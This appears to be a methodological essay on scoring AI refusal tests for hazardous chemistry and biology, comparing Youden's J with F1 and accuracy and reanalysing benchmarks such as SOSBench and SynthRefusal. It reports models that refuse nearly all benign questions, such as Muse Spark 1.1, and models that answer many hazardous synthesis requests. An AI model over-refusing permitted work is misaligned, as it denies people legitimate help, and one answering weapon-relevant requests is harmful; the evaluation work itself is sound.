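F1 rewards a model with no discrimination for refusing more often. If a model refuses at random with probability *q*, about a share *p* of its refusals will be hazardous, so its precision is *p* and its sensitivity is *q*. Its F1 is then about 2pq/(p + q), which rises with *q* and is highest when the model refuses everything:

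F1 of a model that always refuses = 2p/(1 + p)

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every case the same score, calling every case positive maximises its expected F1. This maximum is close to 0 when positive cases are rare and close to 1 when they are common. If refusal counts as the positive result, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on an evenly split test and 0.90 on the synthesis test by Wang and colleagues, which has 232 hazardous and 50 benign molecules. Its F1 is zero if answering counts as the positive result instead.

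If a model always refuses or always answers, its accuracy equals the share of questions for which that response is correct. The constant model that matches the larger class therefore scores higher, as a critic of Finley's tornado forecasts showed. A model that refuses all 282 molecules has an accuracy of 0.82. Chicco and Jurman point out that a coin flip has an expected accuracy of 0.5 on any mix of questions. On most tests, then, one of the constant models looks better than guessing, even though it does not distinguish hazardous questions from safe ones.

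Accuracy can also be higher for whichever of two imperfect classifiers gives the same answer more often, even when its J is lower. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that check whether replies follow a required format. Of the 1,000 replies, 200 belong to the positive class. The first judge catches 25% of these and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other replies. The second catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The first judge has the higher J (0.225 against 0.200), but the second has the higher accuracy (0.84 against 0.83). A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.80.

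They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, to test which score was best for selecting the judge that most accurately ranked five models. Selecting by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as J, found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges' true and false positive rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. Few real judges are that bad, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller in practice.

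### Muse Spark 1.1 as a worked example

In the synthesis test, Muse Spark 1.1 at its high reasoning setting refused 96% of benign targets (averaged over the four ways of writing each molecule), 99% of substances banned in sport and 100% of the other controlled categories. For illustration, these rates can be treated as 232 refusals among 232 hazardous molecules and 48 among 50 benign ones. The next table compares this result with those of the two constant models and the example model from earlier sections, which refuses 85% of hazardous questions and 7% of benign ones.

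| Score on 232 hazardous and 50 benign questions | Muse Spark 1.1 | Refuses everything | Refuses nothing | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.82 | Undefined | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.18 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.66 |
| Youden's J | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

Muse Spark's F1 is only about 0.005 below the example model's, although the example model answers 93% of benign questions and Muse Spark answers 4%. J separates the two models clearly. Muse Spark's J is 0.04, the highest possible at its flag rate, because both of the questions it answered were benign.

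The Matthews coefficient of 0.18 is higher than the J of 0.04, but it depends entirely on those two answers. If Muse Spark had refused one of them, the coefficient would be 0.13, and if it had refused both, the coefficient would be undefined. If one of the two answers had been about a hazardous molecule instead, the coefficient would be 0.07. Rounding could also change it, because a 99% refusal rate for the sports drugs could mean that Muse Spark answered one of the 50. Counting that answer would lower the coefficient to 0.13 and J to 0.036.

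The Matthews coefficient is unstable here because its formula multiplies J by a square root with f(1 − f) in the denominator. When a model flags nearly everything, 1 − f is close to zero and the multiplier becomes large. In this case it is about 4.6, so a different result on one benign molecule, which changes J by 0.02, changes the Matthews coefficient much more.

J also depends on how partial answers are counted, which these refusal rates exclude. Partial answers made up 14% of Muse Spark's replies on benign molecules but only about 2% on controlled ones. J would be roughly 0.15 if they counted as answers and about 0.03 if they counted as refusals, so Muse Spark is a near-constant classifier either way.

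### When a score is undefined

Precision is the share of a model's refusals that are correct, so it is undefined (0/0) for a model that never refuses. The Matthews coefficient is also undefined for a model that refuses everything or nothing. *Mind your prevalence!* writes the coefficient as J divided by a square root that depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and both J and the square root are zero for such a model.

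Software often replaces these undefined values with numbers. The Python library scikit-learn by default returns 0, with a warning, for the precision of a model that never refuses. It also returns 0, without a warning, for the Matthews coefficient of a model that refuses everything or nothing. R's standard correlation function returns a missing value for the same data. Zero is a reasonable convention for the Matthews coefficient because such a model doesn't distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. But a precision of 0 is misleading because it suggests that all the model's refusals were wrong, when it made none.

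J is defined for a model that refuses every question or none, but it is undefined if the test lacks either hazardous or benign questions. Chicco and colleagues show that no substitute value is justified when a class is missing, because the limit of the formula depends on how the counts approach zero. Scikit-learn's balanced accuracy function drops the missing class, gives a warning and returns the proportion of correct results for the remaining class. If a test contained only hazardous questions, a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 would therefore get a balanced accuracy of 0.9. Converting this to J would give 0.8, even though the test contained no benign questions.

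### Sampling error near 0% and 100%

The usual standard error of a rate is √[rate × (1 − rate)/n], where *n* is the number of questions. For a model that refuses none of 50 benign questions, this formula gives zero, as if 50 questions had proved that the model never over-refuses. The Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues use for their refusal rates, avoids this mistake. For *k* refusals among *n* questions, its limits are:

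[2k + z² ± z√(z² + 4k(1 − k/n))] / [2(n + z²)]

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. When *k* is 0, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for 50 questions is 3.84/53.84, or about 7%. A model that refuses none of 50 benign questions might therefore still refuse as many as one in 14 in the long run. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester would need at least 381 benign questions with no refusals.

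The simple 95% interval for J, used earlier for the example model, is:

J ± 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/hazardous questions + FPR × (1 − FPR)/benign questions]

FPR is the false positive rate. This works well enough when both rates are far from 0 and 1. Near the extremes it is better to build the interval from the Wilson limits:

- Lower limit = J − √[(sensitivity − its lower limit)² + (upper limit of FPR − FPR)²]
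- Upper limit = J + √[(upper limit of sensitivity − sensitivity)² + (FPR − its lower limit)²]

For the Muse Spark counts, this gives an interval of about 0.01 to 0.13. Weidener and colleagues also start from Wilson limits but make the interval symmetrical, which would give −0.02 to 0.10 here. Only the second interval includes zero. If the two unrefused questions were drawn at random from the 282, both would be benign about 3% of the time. The counts are therefore strong evidence that the model discriminates little between hazardous and benign questions, but only weak evidence that it discriminates at all.

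### Repeated answers to one prompt

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often ask it more than once. Weidener and colleagues collected five replies to each of the 47 prompts in a class, or 235 replies per class. Kimi K2.6 refused in 95.3% of its replies to dual-use prompts and 91.5% of its replies to benign ones, which gives a J of 0.038. If all the replies are independent, the simple formula gives an interval for J of about −0.01 to 0.08. If the five replies to a prompt always agree, each class effectively has only 47 observations, and the interval widens to about −0.06 to 0.14.

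The correct interval lies between these, depending on how closely the replies to one prompt agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which group related observations and add the covariance between scores in the same group to the usual variance. The result is the ordinary standard error if scores within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as one observation if its scores are identical. On three ordinary benchmarks with related questions, he found that clustering made the standard error 1.1 to about 3 times as large.

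A tester can get a similar result by repeatedly drawing prompts at random, keeping all the replies to each prompt together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this method and warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. This mistake may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. For Kimi, the mistake would make the standard error 55% too small if the replies to each prompt always agreed.

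Repeated replies to the same prompt in the protein-design test probably agreed most of the time. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and 112 of the 115 replies to them changed. Kimi may be less consistent, but the wider interval seems more accurate. Weidener and colleagues report that prompt identity explains only about 2% of the variation in refusals. That figure pools replies from many models, so it mostly reflects disagreement between models about the same prompt, and a single model can still respond to a prompt the same way five times.

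The comparison of the two Opus versions does not depend on how the replies are counted. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the 23 prompts that changed would all change in the same direction about once in four million times. Kimi's J is too small to pass the same checks.

Each further repeat helps less. Miller separates the variance of an average score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Repeats reduce only the second part. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, just to make the answers agree. Lowering it changes the behaviour under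 test, and in one of his examples it triples the variance from the choice of questions.

Different prompts can form a cluster too. Wang and colleagues presented nearly all of their 282 molecules in four ways, as a name, a registry number and two kinds of structural code, which gives over 1,100 prompts. A model that recognises a nerve agent from its name will often recognise it from its structure, so confidence intervals should be calculated with each molecule's prompts as a group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a statistical model with a separate effect for each group, which is an alternative to Miller's formula, typically assumes the same amount of agreement in every group, while Miller's formula takes the agreement directly from the data. This favours Miller's formula if a language model is consistent about some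 molecules and erratic about others.

### What matching adds

*Matched prompts* have the same wording and task and differ only in hazard. Weidener and colleagues treat the two refusal rates in J as independent, but each of their 47 groups contains a benign and a dual-use prompt for the same protein-design task. If a model tends to refuse certain tasks regardless of the protein, its results on the two prompts will be correlated. A tester can then calculate the difference within each pair and use the spread of those differences to estimate the standard error of J.

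Miller gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it also applies to one model that answers two versions of each question. Write SE₁ and SE₂ for the standard errors of the two rates and *r* for the correlation between results in a pair:

Paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With 47 pairs, Kimi's interval for J is about −0.06 to 0.14 without accounting for the matching, and about −0.03 to 0.11 with an assumed correlation of 0.5. The highest correlation that its two refusal rates allow, about 0.73, gives −0.02 to 0.09. Matching makes the estimate more precise, but all three intervals include zero, so 47 pairs are too few to show that Kimi discriminates at all.

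Matching does not narrow the interval when a model responds the same way to every prompt in a class. Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt, so its results in that class did not vary and could not be correlated with anything. Matching still ensures that the two classes contain the same tasks, so a difference in refusals is less likely to come from the mix of questions.

### How many questions a test needs

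For an interval of J ± *m* with the same number of questions in each class, the simple formula gives:

Questions per class = 1.96² × [sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + FPR × (1 − FPR)] / m²

For the example model, with rates of 0.85 and 0.07, an interval of ±0.1 requires 3.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0651)/0.01, or about 74 questions per class. Halving the margin to ±0.05 requires four times as many, about 296. A tester who can't predict the rates should assume 0.5 for both, which requires about 193 questions per class for ±0.1.

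These figures assume different questions, each asked once. Repeating questions only slightly reduces the number needed. If two replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, asking each question five times would lower the requirement from 74 questions per class to about 62, but would require 310 replies per class instead of 74.

Uneven classes also widen the interval for a given number of questions. With 232 hazardous and 50 benign questions, the interval for the example model is about ±0.084, compared with ±0.072 if the 282 questions were split evenly. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 benign questions, so adding hazardous ones would barely reduce it.

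Testing models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing takes fewer questions for a given margin of error because their measured refusal rates vary less, but testers usually want a much smaller margin for these models. A test would need about 655 unmatched prompts per class to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a J of 0.038 from zero at Kimi's refusal rates. That is probably not worth the money, because any J between −0.06 and 0.14 is already low enough to reject Kimi for protein-design work that needs both safety and usefulness.

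### When a near-constant model can still rank hazards

J is calculated from a model's yes-or-no results. A model or filter with a low J may still have a more detailed estimate of how hazardous each question is, but use a cut-off that is in the wrong place. Suppose a filter scores each question from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a chosen value. The next table shows invented results for such a filter on 100 hazardous and 100 benign questions.

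| Filter blocks scores above | Hazardous questions blocked | Benign questions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 98 | 60 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 85 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 75 | 40 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 95 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

The scores are the same in every row. With a cut-off of 5, the filter's results resemble Muse Spark's, and with a cut-off of 95 they resemble those of a model that answers everything. With a cut-off of 50, the filter discriminates as well as the example model.

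The *ROC curve* plots the share of hazardous questions blocked against the share of benign questions blocked, for every cut-off. Collot and colleagues describe J as the vertical distance between a point on this curve and the diagonal line where the two shares are equal. Every ROC curve runs from the point where the filter blocks nothing to the point where it blocks everything, and J is zero at both ends, even if the filter ranks questions perfectly. The area under the curve is the probability that a random hazardous question has a higher score than a random benign one. This area is about 0.92 for the filter in the table. It would be 0.5 if the scores were unrelated to hazard, and no cut-off would help.

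A tester who sees only whether a model refused or answered each question has one point on the ROC curve and cannot draw the rest. Asking each question several times and counting the refusals can provide a rough score. If a model refuses one question five times out of five and another three times out of five, a cut-off of four refusals would separate them. This works only if the replies vary, because a model that always refuses gives every question the same score.

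Openly harmful prompts can also show whether a model that refuses almost nothing has a high cut-off for refusing. On the main protein-design test, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super refused 0.4% of benign prompts and 6.8% of dual-use prompts, for a J of 0.064. On 15 further prompts that asked openly for harmful results, it refused 89.3% of the time. Its low refusal rate on the main test therefore seems to reflect a high cut-off more than an inability to recognise danger. Mistral Large 3 also refused almost nothing on the main test, but it refused only 1.3% of the openly harmful requests, so there is no sign that it ranks prompts by danger well enough for a lower cut-off to help.

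Instructions can change a model's cut-off for refusing, but they don't always improve it. Weidener and colleagues told five models to refuse any request that might help someone make a harmful biological agent, and to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing less than 1% of 36 prompts to 86.7%. They report results by hazard level only for the two Claude models in this experiment, so it is unclear how well Nova Pro's extra refusals matched the hazards. Its overall refusal rate does limit how high J could be. If the borderline and dual-use prompts, which made up two-thirds of the set, all count as hazardous, Nova Pro's J under the new instruction was at most 0.40.

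An indiscriminate filter can also hide a good classifier. If a filter blocks a random share *r* of the questions that a model would have answered, sensitivity rises by r × (1 − sensitivity) and the false positive rate (FPR) rises by r × (1 − FPR), so the new J is (1 − r) times the old one. If the filter blocks 95% of the questions the example model would answer, J falls from 0.78 to 0.04, about the same as Muse Spark's. An outside tester would see a service that refuses nearly everything. The provider could restore the original J by removing the filter, without retraining the model.

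## Tests that ask only hazardous questions

Many safety tests contain only questions that a model should refuse. Such a test can estimate sensitivity or a *harmful-answer rate*, the share of hazardous questions that get a reply the judge rates as harmful. The two don't always add up to 100%, because a vague or mistaken reply may be neither a refusal nor harmful.

Specificity and J can't be calculated without benign questions. Precision is misleading without them, because all the questions a model could refuse are hazardous, so any model that refuses at least once gets 100%.

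Sensitivity alone puts limits on J. J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which must be between 0 and 1, so J lies between sensitivity − 1 and sensitivity. If a model refuses 3% of hazardous questions, its J cannot exceed 0.03, whatever benign questions a tester adds later. If it refuses 95%, its J could be anything from −0.05 to 0.95, so a good result on a one-class test is less informative than a bad one.

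In the biology test by Weidener and colleagues, nine of the models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but they also refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of benign prompts. J calculated from these two groups of prompts is at least 0.92 for Grok and at most 0.09 for Kimi, although both would have passed a test with only the dangerous prompts.

### How SOSBench tests chemistry

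*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 hazardous prompts, 500 each for chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The hazardous terms come from regulations and official standards.

The chemistry prompts start from NFPA 704, an American standard that rates the hazards of materials for emergency crews. Jiang and colleagues chose chemicals with the highest rating for both flammability and instability, and looked up their synonyms, formulas and trade names in PubChem, a public database. They put these terms into templates for harmful requests, then used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the results and make them more varied.

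SOSBench's chemistry prompts are mostly about fires and explosives. The criteria for selecting them don't include toxicity, so a good score is little evidence of how a model handles questions about nerve agents. SOSBench puts illegal drugs under pharmacology, where most models did worse than in chemistry. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 41.8% of the pharmacology prompts and 12.2% of the chemistry prompts.

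Three small models then answered the prompts. If none of them gave a harmful reply to any of several prompts about a term, Jiang and colleagues excluded those prompts, reasoning that stronger models would probably also refuse them or not know the answer. This makes the test harder, but the score doesn't estimate sensitivity to all hazardous questions about these chemicals. That sensitivity is probably higher, since the filter removed questions that models tend to refuse.

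GPT-5 judges each reply against a written policy. A reply passes only if it is a refusal, with or without general safety advice, so the share that passes is close to sensitivity. Any direct help is a violation, even if only partly correct. GPT-5 also reads any reasoning that the tested model shows.

On replies that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-5 agreed with them 85% of the time, compared with 64% for keyword matching. They had dropped the replies they were unsure about, so agreement across all replies would presumably be lower. The judge's errors matter most for the safest models. If it wrongly marked 10% of refusals as violations, a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of 10%, close to the best results here:

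| Model | Version | Violations on chemistry prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | February 2025 | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 83.4% |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error on GPT-5's rate is about three percentage points, so the first two models are too close to separate. The rates also depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a setting called thinking. Turning thinking off raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate to 30.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 16.6% to 12.8%.

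A model may also pass because it doesn't know the answer. Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same terms, and concluded that ignorance explained only a small share of the safe replies. That conclusion relies on the models' own reports. Having the models answer harmless questions about the same chemicals would be a better check, because a model that didn't recognise a formula couldn't answer those either.

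### Two question sets, two different rankings

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports tests of 18 models available by 10 July 2025. The tests used SOSBench's chemistry prompts and 454 harmful chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, another science benchmark. Llama-3.1-8b refused 92.7% of the SciKnowEval questions, while five other models refused between 1.3% and 3.3%.

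| Model | Refusals, SciKnowEval | Refusals, SOSBench chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| o4-mini | 45.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 29.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| QwQ-32b | 3.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3-32b, with thinking | 3.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 2.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 1.3% | 53.8% |

SOSBench and SciKnowEval are both meant to measure how well a model refuses harmful chemistry questions, but GPT-4o's sensitivity is 0.76 on SOSBench and 0.10 on SciKnowEval. The ranking of models also differs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often on SOSBench but came fifth on SciKnowEval. Llama-3.1-8b came first on SciKnowEval and fourth on SOSBench, and it was the only model to refuse more often on SciKnowEval than on SOSBench.

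On SciKnowEval, every model except Llama-3.1-8b refused fewer than half of the questions. Either nearly all developers had failed to prepare their models for such requests, or a sensible chemist would answer many of the questions. The laboratory takes the first view and describes the answers as widespread unsafe compliance. But Qwen-2.5-72b refused 59.6% of SciKnowEval's harmful biology questions and only 1.3% of the chemistry ones. This gap is large enough to justify asking chemists to recheck the labels. If the labels are right, the five models that refused least often have a J of at most 0.033 on these questions.

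Llama-3.1-8b's 92.7% refusal rate on hazardous questions is compatible with any J from −0.07 to 0.93. The model may distinguish hazardous questions from benign ones well, or it may refuse any question that contains a suspicious word. It also had the lowest score of the 18 models on WMDP-Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons. That low score doesn't prove that its refusals were indiscriminate, but the laboratory had no benign questions to test whether they were.

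The laboratory also combines these results into a chemical safety score by averaging the two refusal rates with the shares of questions that a model got wrong on three tests of chemical knowledge. A program that refused everything would score 100%. The laboratory suggests 51.3% as a warning line. Llama-3.1-8b scores about 68% and is the only model above the line, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scores about 48%.

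Scoring can matter as much as the choice of questions. On SOSBench chemistry, the laboratory's refusal rate for GPT-4o (76.4%) is close to the share of replies that passed in Jiang and colleagues' test (74.6%). For DeepSeek-R1, the laboratory's refusal rate is 61.0%, but only 16.6% of replies passed in Jiang and colleagues' test. Some of that gap may arise because their judge counts harmful material in R1's visible reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. The versions of R1 and the prompts may also differ, since the laboratory counts 600 prompts instead of 500.

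### Newer results

All these models now have successors. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025, covers models from 15 developers. Only 30% of the models refused more than 80% of SOSBench's chemistry prompts, and 25% refused fewer than 40%. Refusal rates had barely improved in a year.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 2,400 hazardous questions. It gives each model a single refusal rate across 12 disciplines, including law and economics, so its figures are only a rough guide to chemistry. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the questions and its newer GPT-5.4 refused 18.8%.

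They also gave each answer a harm score of up to 5, based on how severe the question was, how workable the answer was and how much it added to public information. Excluding refusals, o3's answers averaged 3.37 and GPT-5.4's averaged 1.78. A refusal rate counts all these answers as equal misses. GPT-5.4 answered 4.6 times as many hazardous questions as o3, but its average harm over all questions, with refusals counted as zero, was only 2.4 times as high. Here the refusal rates ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the difference in harm between them.

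### Does Forbidden Science have a hazardous class?

Noever and McKee (2025) put 512 prompts to four models in *Forbidden Science*. Of these prompts, 86% are about controlled substances, 9% about chemicals for recycling plastic and 5% about hazardous industrial substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, Grok-2 20% and GPT-3.5-turbo 10%, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

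Noever and McKee present their test largely as a study of over-refusal, motivated partly by an Anthropic model's refusal to discuss chemical methods of recycling plastic. If every prompt were hazardous, the refusal rates would be sensitivities, and Claude's 73% would make it by far the safest of the four models, but it would be the worst if every prompt were benign.

The three published examples suggest a mixture of hazardous and benign questions. One asks for the synthesis of a designer drug, which surely belongs in the hazardous class, and every model except Mistral's refused. Another asks about industrial uses of steroid compounds, which seems benign, and only Grok-2 refused. The third asks how to make fentanyl a safer or more effective medicine. Only Claude refused, and chemists could reasonably disagree about whether it should have.

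The 73% is therefore the share of prompts flagged in an unlabelled set. Claude's J is at most 0.54 if half the prompts are hazardous, but could be as high as 1 if 73% are. Mistral's J is zero however the prompts are labelled, as long as some are hazardous and some are not.

### Why one-class tests are still useful

A model that gives real help with a chemical weapon has failed badly, even if it never refuses a benign question. For the most severe hazards, a developer could reasonably set a minimum sensitivity and check it before looking at any other score, and a test with only hazardous questions is enough for that check.

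A test that asks only hazardous questions needs to be large to estimate a model's miss rate precisely. If a model refused all 15 of the openly harmful prompts used by Weidener and colleagues, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate would be about 20%. With 500 prompts and no misses, it would be about 0.8%. Writing only hazardous questions leaves more time to cover many substances. Li and colleagues started from 1,548 controlled substances across seven disciplines, and the synthesis test by Wang and colleagues has 232 hazardous molecules.

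SOSBench suits this purpose less well than its size suggests. GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts from all six sciences by task and classed 37% as requests for some kind of harmful writing and 24% as requests for instructions. A model that fails to refuse may therefore be writing a misleading article rather than a recipe for an explosive. Li and colleagues also found that SOSBench's questions tend to fall at the lower levels of their hazard scale, although they were comparing it with their own benchmark and mostly used language models to assign the levels. Separate refusal rates for the most severe questions would be more useful than one average.

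### What a benign set would need

Turning SOSBench's chemistry prompts into a two-class test would require benign questions about the same chemicals, with the same formulas and trade names. Otherwise a model could get a high J by refusing every mention of an explosive compound. NFPA 704 is meant for emergency crews, so firefighters' questions about storage, spills and evacuation are an obvious source. Others could cover detection, transport rules and ordinary industrial uses. Li and colleagues write their benign questions in a similar way. They keep the alarming words of a hazardous question but change its purpose to a protective one.

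The benign questions should also match the hazardous ones in task and difficulty. Since many SOSBench prompts ask for a piece of writing, some benign ones should ask for a safety leaflet or a training handout. GPT-4.1 rated 57% of SOSBench prompts as hard to answer. If the benign questions were easy ones from a school textbook, a model could do well by refusing anything difficult.

Researchers should not select benign questions on the basis that existing models refuse them, because that would make specificity look too low, just as the filter in SOSBench probably makes sensitivity look too low. Chemists should also label the questions as hazardous or benign without seeing how any model responded. Forbidden Science may need only this labeling, because its 512 prompts probably include both kinds already, although most of the benign ones would be about drugs.

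## Chemistry tests with hazardous and benign questions

Few chemistry tests contain both hazardous and benign questions. In some of these, the two classes differ only in the substance, and in others they also differ in the task.

### Knowing a hazard and refusing a request

*ChemSafetyBench*, an early attempt from 2024, has over 30,000 prompts about roughly 1,700 chemicals and sets language models three tasks. The property task is to judge whether a substance has a certain hazard, such as irritating the eyes. The usage task is to judge whether a precaution, such as wearing fire-resistant gloves, makes sense. Both need only a yes or a no, and the right answer comes from the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme for classifying and labelling hazardous chemicals. The synthesis task is to explain how to make a product from given starting materials.

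The property and usage questions are about hazardous chemicals, but a model should answer all of them, so a refusal test would class them as benign. The danger is a wrong answer, such as telling a user that a poisonous pesticide is harmless. A "yes" is the positive result, so sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the model confirms, and specificity is the share of false claims about hazards that it rejects. A model could get a perfect J on these questions and still explain how to make a nerve agent, while a model that knows no chemistry could refuse every dangerous request because of a few alarming words.

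None of the models, including GPT-4o, did much better than guessing on the yes-or-no tasks. Vicuna, a small open model, had an F1 close to GPT-4's, although it did badly on synthesis. *ChemSafetyBench* attributes Vicuna's score to biased guessing, which can raise F1 while J stays near zero. Giving GPT-4o access to Google and Wikipedia improved its accuracy on a small sample, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem. Search would help less with a model that can identify a request as dangerous but answers it anyway.

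The synthesis task is closer to a refusal test. About 26% of its products are safe chemicals, mostly of the kind found in school textbooks, so it could have been used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Instead, the main results are safety and quality scores from 1 to 10, which GPT-4o assigns. To score safety, GPT-4o lists the chemicals in a reply, looks up their hazards in an outside database and rates the reply. A good answer to a benign question could therefore lose points because an ordinary laboratory reagent is corrosive. A model that refused every question would presumably get the top safety score.

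One of the synthesis templates asks only which safety precautions to follow while making a product. If the product is on a control list, the test counts a refusal as safe behaviour, even though the person asking may go ahead with the reaction anyway. All the models tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### How SynthRefusal works

The main set of SynthRefusal, a synthesis test by Wang and colleagues, has 50 benign molecules, 50 drugs from Schedules I to IV, 50 substances banned in sport, 50 poisons, 50 chemical-warfare agents and 32 explosives. They tested 11 models from five companies, nearly all at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

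A reply can have one of five outcomes:

- a clean refusal
- an answer
- a partial disclosure, which ends in refusal after giving away some of the chemistry
- a failure to identify the molecule
- an answer about the wrong molecule

The refusal rate is the number of clean refusals divided by the total number of clean refusals and answers. It leaves out partial disclosures and both kinds of identification failure. Excluding identification failures is sensible, because failing to read a structure isn't a judgement about its hazard. But the exclusions mean that two models' rates may come from somewhat different sets of molecules. Nobody checked whether the answers would work in a laboratory, so a miss in this test means that the model was willing to help, but its answer may not be a usable recipe.

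The next table gives the results at high effort (or the default setting for DeepSeek), averaged over four ways of writing each molecule. Sensitivity is the average over the five hazardous categories.

| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 7% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 6% | 0.58 | 0.78 |
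| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 39% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| GPT-Rosalind | 16% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 96% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The published refusal rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash are inconsistent. The table lists 15% for poisons, 1% for chemical-warfare agents and 0% for the other three categories. These rates average 3%, but the table gives the average as 0%. A separate breakdown by notation shows 0% for three notations and 1% for the fourth, which fits the published average, so the 15% is probably a misprint. If the 15% were correct, J would be 0.03, and DeepSeek V4 Flash would still be a near-constant classifier.

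GPT-Rosalind's low J is deliberate. OpenAI has relaxed the model's safeguards and restricts access to it. Approved buyers might well want it to answer questions that a public model should refuse.

GPT-5.5's lead is fairly secure, but the order of the next three models is uncertain. If each molecule counts once, however many notations it appears in, Fable 5's J has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, so the gap of 0.08 between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

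The two models have similar values of J but make very different errors. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 37% of the hazardous requests and refused none of the benign ones, while Fable 5 answered 6% of the hazardous requests and refused 39% of the benign ones. If one question in 1,000 is hazardous, Fable 5 has the lower expected loss only if answering a hazardous question is more than about 1,260 times as bad as refusing a benign one.

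### What each category hides

Substances banned in sport lower nearly every model's average. Without them, J rises from 0.63 to 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.58 to 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 for Fable 5, which refused 73% of that category. This widens the gap between Fable 5 and the two models above it.

J can be most misleading for the most hazardous chemicals. On chemical-warfare agents alone, Opus 5 has a higher J than Fable 5 (0.66 versus 0.59), but it answered 34% of the hazardous requests, while Fable 5 answered 2%. Few people in charge of a public service would choose Opus 5 on this evidence, even though it refused none of the benign molecules. Requiring a minimum sensitivity for this category could rule it out.

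Some misses seem to reflect policy more than failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for about 87% of Schedule I drugs, 74% of Schedule II, 32% of Schedule III and 21% of Schedule IV. These rates are based on few drugs, but they follow the order of the legal schedules. GPT-5.5 refused more than 90% in every schedule. SynthRefusal's average gives GPT-5.5 the better score because it treats all four schedules as equally hazardous. A chemist who thinks it is acceptable for a model to discuss how Valium is made would count many of Gemini's misses as correct answers.

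More reasoning usually led to more refusals, but it didn't always raise J. From low to high effort, GPT-5.5's sensitivity rose from 78% to 85% and its false positive rate from 3% to 7%, so J rose from 0.75 to 0.78. Opus 5's sensitivity rose 13 points, and it refused no benign molecules. Fable 5's sensitivity rose 3 points, but its false positive rate rose 13 points, so J fell from 0.65 to 0.55. J would probably rise with effort instead if partial disclosures counted as refusals.

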